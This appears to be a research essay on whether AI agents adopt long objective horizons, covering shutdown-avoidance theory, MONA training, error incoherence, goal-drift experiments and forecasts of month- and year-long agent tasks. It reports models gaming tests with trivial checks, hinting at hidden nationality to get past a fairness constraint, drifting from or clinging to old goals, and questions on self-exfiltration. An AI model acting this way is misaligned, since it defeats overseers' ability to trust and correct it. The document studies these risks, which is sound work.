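A state counts only if the agent's visits to it, discounted like rewards, add up to more than one. If the agent first reaches the state on its tenth step and returns every ten steps, the discount factor γ must be above 0.93. If it first arrives on its hundredth step and returns every 100 steps, γ must be above 0.993. A more patient agent (one with a higher γ) therefore has more states that count, and a larger share of its possible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

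This makes the result much less useful for judging whether an agent adopts the horizon it is assigned. Krakovna and Kramar list a high discount factor among their simplifying assumptions and do not show that training would produce one. If an agent gives no weight to anything beyond its current task, few states may count and the theorem may predict little about it.

The proof also assumes that the agent learns a goal, and that every goal that fits the training is equally likely. Both assumptions are doubtful. Turner's account allows for agents with many separate habits and no overall goal. If an agent has shut down on request in thousands of training runs, it seems more likely to have learned a goal that includes complying than it would be if all fitting goals were equally likely.

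Two further assumptions exclude many ordinary cases. The agent must be unable to return to any state it saw in training, but a coding agent at a new company will still see familiar files and commands. Rewards must never be negative. Developers often give agents a small penalty for every step to make them finish quickly, which could make shutting down more attractive than continuing.

### Limiting how far training rewards planning

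Developers can change training so that it does not reward planning over many steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose doing this through myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for rewards that arrive later, but MONA gives it credit only for its own reward, as if the discount factor γ were 0. To keep the agent useful, an overseer also scores each step by predicting how much it will help with the rest of the task, without seeing how the step turns out.

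If the town wants its trees alive in ten years, the overseer could approve planting a hardy species because it will probably survive, and the agent's choice would then serve a ten-year objective. But if the agent took control of the town's water supply, it would earn credit for that step only if the overseer thought it was a good idea, however many trees it eventually saved. MONA thus removes the incentive only for long plans that the overseer wouldn't endorse.

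Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a small Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and then for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. With MONA it earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

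In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. Nationality always predicted the right answer in the artificial data, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and it scored about as well as it could have without knowing the nationality.

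The hints returned when the researchers based approval of a step on how well a fixed copy of the model then finished the task. An overseer who waits to see whether a plan works before approving it can bring back the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

The main drawback is that an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move AlphaGo made in its match against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. A developer can compromise by counting the next M steps fully and ignoring everything after them. In a simple grid world, a longer horizon tended to improve performance, but it also made the agent more likely to block a camera so that it could score twice.

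MONA has other gaps. An agent can still mislead the overseer in a single step, and the finished system could still have long-term aims. Short-sighted training doesn't necessarily produce short-sighted behaviour; a model trained only to predict the next word, for example, can write a coherent paragraph. Two of the three experiments had only two steps, far fewer than a year of running a shop would involve. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on today's systems because the risks it addresses are still limited. Developers also have a competitive reason not to use it, since a rival that trains on actual profits will probably report higher ones.

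### Whether errors become less coherent as reasoning lengthens

An agent could also fail to pursue a long objective because its behaviour becomes too erratic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. The paper defines *error-incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance. A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0.

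The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the greater the share of error that came from variance. Harder questions need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were still more incoherent than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate.

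Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. If so, agents on long assignments would be less likely to carry out the sustained plans that the power-seeking argument requires.

But a model can behave very steadily even when variance makes up a high share of its error. Suppose one model has 40 units of error, half of it from variance, and another has 10 units, 80% of it from variance. The second model is more incoherent by this measure, even though it has 8 units of variance and the first has 20. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the "Hot Mess" paper shifts between this technical meaning of "incoherent" and the ordinary one.

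*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measure can give odd results. On a three-option question, a model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score of 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. A model whose most common answer is correct has no bias, so all its error counts as variance.

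This matters most for the paper's finding that larger models were sometimes more incoherent, especially on hard questions. Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the same data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On all four, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest.

They did not retest the finding about longer reasoning, which has a different weakness. A short argument may support only one answer to a question, while longer arguments could make several look plausible. If so, the pattern might come from the questions rather than from longer reasoning making the models erratic.

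Even real variance doesn't necessarily prevent an agent from pursuing a long objective. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number, so the average of ten answers has a tenth of the variance of one. They note that this is often impractical in the real world because actions can be hard to undo. An agent running a shop can't average ten signed contracts, but it can compare ten drafts before signing one. It can also correct many of its random mistakes by checking its balance every week, and so still make money steadily.

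Newer models look consistent on short questions. Graham and colleagues asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, 175 questions 20 times each. One question was what the model would do if it could copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. Another model grouped the answers into incompatible positions, and there were only 1.06 positions per question on average. Specialised training could undo this consistency, as a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. These were single answers, so they show little about whether the newer models would stay consistent through a month of work.

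### Whether agents keep to a goal over long runs

Studies of *goal drift* measure whether an agent moves away from its assigned goal during a run. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) have an agent manage a simulated fund's shares. It might be told to minimise carbon emissions, while emails and news stories push it towards profit. The drift score is how much less of its budget the agent puts into shares that suit its goal when it is under this pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

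The researchers tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs for each setting. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make a profit. Telling agents that the assigned goal was their only goal reduced drift considerably.

In a harder version, the agent had to make money first as a means to its real goal, then switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. This version is closer to the concern about power, because an agent that loses track of why it was making money may keep making it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, even after 64 steps, though in the hardest settings it sometimes failed to sell shares it no longer needed.

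Arike and colleagues found little sign that the length of the run itself caused the drift. When they replaced the money-making phase with a single message of the same length, most drift disappeared. When they filled the phase with meaningless replies from the agent, drift increased with the number of replies. The agents seem to have been copying the pattern of their earlier actions rather than coming to value money. The evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

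In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 steps under pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift. But several began to drift when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Agents that brief their replacements on a long project could therefore pass on a mistaken goal, even if each agent would have kept to the right one by itself.

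Some agents also kept pursuing an old goal after their instructions changed. Partway through a run, Menon and colleagues edited the original instructions to change the goal from profit to lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. The models that kept the old goal may have missed the edit, since no new message announced it. Even so, an owner who plans to limit an agent by changing its assignment every month needs to be sure the agent will notice the change.

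An agent in a team can put its own role ahead of the shared goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a checking agent that keeps rejecting results that are already good enough. Restoring an agent to an earlier saved state often wouldn't help with mistakes of this kind. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, and restoring the agent would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

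The newest model in the two share-trading studies, GPT-5.1, is about a year old. Leading models from late 2026 complete Vending-Bench's simulated year without their performance declining, so they would probably keep to a goal for 30 steps of share trading.

But an agent can keep to a goal without planning for the distant future. Each step in the share-trading simulation is a quarter of a year, so 30 steps cover seven and a half years. The right choice hardly changes from one quarter to the next, and an agent that treated each quarter as a separate task could score just as well as one that planned for the whole period.

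A more direct test would put an agent in the same simulated shop with a deadline of 30 days, a year or no deadline, and compare how much it invests early. An agent that adopts the assigned horizon should do the ten-day supplier search when it has a year and skip it when it has a month. If it searches in both cases, or in neither, its horizon probably comes from training.

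## When assigned tasks could reach months and years

Nobody has tracked how the objective horizons of assigned tasks change over time, so there is no trend to extend. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps growing at its recent rate, by mid-2027 they could complete half of the software tasks that take a person a month, and by mid-2028 half of those that take a year. Other reasonable starting points and doubling times move these dates by years. All of these dates are estimates of what agents could do, and people may not assign them such tasks by then.

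### From a working week to a working year

The calculation needs a starting length, a target length and a doubling time:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ start)

Faisal reports about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which can be read as a 50% METR time horizon of 40 hours. A working month, about 167 hours, is 2.1 doublings away, and a working year, about 2,000 hours, is 5.6 doublings away. At the 3.6-month doubling time in the same report, agents would reach a month's work about 7 months after GPT-6 Astra's release and a year's work about 20 months after it. At the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to early 2025, they would take 14 and 40 months.

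GPT-6 Astra was already public when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on November 20. The two dates are therefore no later than about June 2027 and July 2028 on the fast trend, and January 2028 and March 2030 on the slow one.

An agent that reaches these thresholds still fails half the time. For 80% success, the starting point is 8 hours, based on the earlier estimate of 7 to 10 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Workplace results give much lower starting points. The curve fitted earlier to OpenAI's October success rates puts 50% success at tasks of 2 hours 13 minutes, and Naam's comparison implies 80% success at tasks of about 12 minutes.

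| Starting point | Length now | Months until a working month (fast / slow trend) | Months until a working year (fast / slow trend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 40 hours | 7 / 14 | 20 / 40 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | About 8 hours | 16 / 31 | 29 / 56 |
| OpenAI's own work, 50% success | 2 hours 13 minutes | 22 / 44 | 35 / 69 |
| OpenAI's own work, 80% success | About 12 minutes | 35 / 68 | 48 / 93 |

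Assigned tasks could therefore reach a month of work between mid-2027 and mid-2032, and a year of work between mid-2028 and mid-2034. Starting from 12 minutes instead of 40 hours adds 7.6 doublings, which take a little over two years on the fast trend and about four and a half years on the slow one.

The lower two rows assume that workplace lengths grow as fast as benchmark lengths, which may be wrong. At 50% success, OpenAI's workplace figure doubled about every five months between March and October. At that rate, a month's work would be 31 months away and a year's work 49 months away. At 80% success, the figure rose only from 12.7 to 16.4 minutes, a doubling every 19 months, which would put a month's work about 15 years away and a year's work about 20. But the 80% rate is a poor basis for a forecast because it comes from two readings seven months apart, on a curve extended far below the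 shortest tasks in the data.

The first row applies to a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer. A manager who wants to replace a month of an experienced colleague's work would probably have to wait longer. On one small set of repairs, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio holds for long jobs, a job that takes a maintainer a month would take a contractor 5 to 18 months, and the manager would have to wait an extra 8 to 15 months, on the fast trend, for an agent that can do it.

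Errors in METR's timing of people matter less, since ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 moves each date by only about four to eight months.

### Whether the doubling time will hold

Extrapolating the trend from 2019 to 2025 has already underestimated progress in 2026. The trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and even Cotra's higher January forecast gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. A horizon of 40 hours in November is more than double what the trend implied.

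Growth could also slow. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in the data would give very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out. The nearly straight line that Nguyen and Fithian found above 30 minutes supports a steady trend over the range they studied, but a working year is far beyond that range.

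A small, steady change in the doubling time has little effect on the date for a month's work but a large effect on later dates. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, a month's work is still about 7 months away, but a year's work is 16 months away instead of 20, and agents pass every task length within 36 months. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, a year's work is 26 months away.

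The length of tasks AI can complete could double faster because AI helps to build better AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this loop using the share of AI research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. In the model, progress keeps accelerating on its own only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both quantities. The paper estimates that each doubling of research produces 3.45 doublings of the first, based partly on METR's time-horizon measurements, and 1.07 doublings of the second, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations. The model holds computing power and the number of human researchers fixed, so even without self-sustaining acceleration, real progress may not slow while companies keep adding to both.

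Some forecasters have stopped relying on METR's trend for their main estimate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used it to predict when an AI company would rather dismiss its software engineers than give up AI for coding. They now call the method serviceable but weak. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. The three forecasters prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

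### What the dates leave out

Someone who assigns a year-long project may need much better than a 50% chance of success. With a β of 1 in METR's curve, an agent that completes 98% of month-long tasks needs a 50% horizon of about 8,200 hours, or four working years. That is 28 months away on the fast trend and 54 months away on the slow one. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate.

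A low success rate is tolerable if failures are easy to detect. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its year-long projects and a person can check each attempt in 100 hours. Each success would take two attempts on average, so checking would take 200 hours, a tenth of the time a person would need to do the project. If faults show up only after months of use, the failed half of the projects may do damage before anyone identifies them.

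The dates also don't account for cost or how soon people change their habits. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) studied whether organisations buy software or have agents build it, a choice where both factors matter. Agents' abilities and the amount of new public software rose sharply from about early 2025. Yet bought software's share of American investment also grew, as did installations of the commercial products they tracked. Individual decisions may be changing first. In a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one purchase because it could build the software with coding agents.

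Malo and colleagues' comparison of costs suggests why buyers might wait. Building software includes the costs of checking it, moving to it, maintaining it and dealing with its failures, and a better agent doesn't necessarily reduce those costs. For example, a subscription at $1,000 a month would cost $36,000 over three years. An agent might write a replacement for $500, but if staff spent $15,000 checking it and $600 a month maintaining it, the three-year total would be $37,100, and buying would be cheaper even if the agent were free.

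People can change their habits faster when nobody has to approve the change. A programmer can switch from asking questions on the website Stack Overflow to asking an AI system in a minute. Programmers asked 986 questions on the site in September 2026, 99.1% below the 2022 level, although the decline began years before ChatGPT. Handing over year-long projects may catch on more slowly, because it usually involves a budget, a contract and somebody who is accountable for the result.

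Even with all these delays included, the estimate would only cover when tasks could become longer, not when they could become open-ended. People could already assign open-ended tasks to much weaker agents in 2025, as Anthropic did with Claudius.

### The case for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects much faster change than the table suggests. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

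Their biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that large by November.

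They checked the forecast with several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research at each level of automation gives late 2027. When they adjusted their full model to match the factor of 1.7, the median was February 2027.

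These methods agree partly because they share evidence, much of it from one company. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, applying the same 80% share gives AI a factor of only about 1.2, which Lifland and colleagues assume for May in one version of their model. There would then have been no acceleration since the spring to extrapolate. METR also reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

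In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the same assessment, without having seen the redacted parts. If the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Tadepalli's simulations put the odds that it compounds at close to even.

The group's forecast dates have moved a lot in one year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November all the forecasters thought 2027 likely. Large revisions are reasonable when the evidence changes this quickly, but they suggest that the next revision could also be large.

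Naam rejects such forecasts because agents at OpenAI and Google succeed only on much shorter tasks. The two sides rely mainly on evidence from different companies, so Anthropic's research could be accelerating as METR estimates while OpenAI's agents do as poorly on long tasks as Naam calculates. Naam wants Anthropic to publish workplace data like OpenAI's, which would help settle the matter.

### The case for slower change

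Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If AI finds promising drugs sooner, for example, clinical trials would still take years. They treat such obstacles as something to reform, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. They therefore don't expect today's delays to be permanent.

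They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and its performance on open-ended work. In the first results from CRUX, their programme of open-ended tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. METR's tests of judgment support this view. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks was no surprise.

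These results show a gap, but showing that it is widening would require repeated measurements of both kinds of work. TasteVal has the best such series, and it shows rapid improvement at choosing experiments, though on tasks that still have a score. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, this part of their case will weaken, but clinical trials and company budgets will still take as long as before.

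Both groups could be right about different kinds of organizations. An AI company can use a new model in its own research within days, without persuading a customer or a regulator. A hospital may take years to allow an agent to manage its purchasing. Long assignments would then appear in AI research well before they became common elsewhere, and the two would need separate forecasts.

| Source | What it predicts | Date | Does it forecast what people will assign? |
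|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues (November) | AI that could replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | No, it forecasts capability |
| Cotra (November) | Superintelligence, if acceleration compounds | Within a year | No, it forecasts capability |
| Tadepalli | Self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations | None | No, it models the pace of AI progress |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Organisations will set the pace of AI's effects | None | Only indirectly, through how fast organisations change |
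| Malo and colleagues | Ability to build software may affect single purchases before the market | None | No, they call their projections an extrapolation, not a forecast of switching |

Lifland and colleagues' milestone comes closest to implying open-ended assignments. A company with no human researchers would have nobody to break its research into small tasks, so its managers might tell the agents to improve the next model. But the definition describes what a company would prefer if it had to choose, so a real company could keep its researchers and still give the agents one experiment at a time.

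### How to measure the objective horizon

METR can time a person doing a task, but timing can't measure how far ahead an instruction reaches. That depends on what the user wants, and users often don't say. "Improve our website" could mean improving it by Friday or continuing to improve it for as long as the company exists. Benchmarks can't show how the time span of assigned tasks has changed either, because they measure how agents perform on tasks the benchmarks' designers chose.

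Company records also hide standing objectives. If an agent adjusts a shop's prices every night, a log may show 365 short sessions a year rather than one continuing assignment. Anthropic had a version of this problem in its February study, where it could not reliably link an agent's separate actions. Standing objectives also have no finite length, so a few of them make an average length meaningless. A useful series would instead report the share of assignments whose results still count after a day, a month and a year, and the share with no end date.

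A developer could produce one by sampling assignments every three months and recording a few facts about each. A bug fix and a trading agent show how the answers would differ:

| What to record | Fixing a bug | Trading for profit |
|---|---|---|
| Last date on which results count | When the repair passes its tests | None |
| What happens if nobody renews the assignment | It ends anyway | It continues |
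| What carries over between sessions | Nothing | Money, records and the goal itself |
| Resources the agent can add to | None | Its own profits |

The last date should come from the instruction or from how the owner judges success. If neither gives one, the record should list "unstated" rather than a guess, and a short survey of users could check whether they would still care about the result a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI classifiers to sort agents' work by length and autonomy, so they could also sort it by last date, with people checking some of the labels. For a team of agents, the classifier would need the coordinator's instructions as well as the workers'.

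The answer would depend heavily on what is counted. A firm might start 1,000 one-hour tasks a day, spread evenly around the clock, and also have ten agents running continuously with standing objectives. Over 30 days, the standing objectives would make up about one in 3,000 of its assignments. But at any given moment, about 42 short tasks would be running alongside those ten agents, so nearly one running agent in five would have a standing objective. The share of money and permissions those ten agents control could be higher still, and it matters more for the argument about power than either count.

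The series would also have to follow the same customers over time. If many new customers arrive with small jobs, the overall share of standing objectives could fall even if every existing customer assigned more of them.
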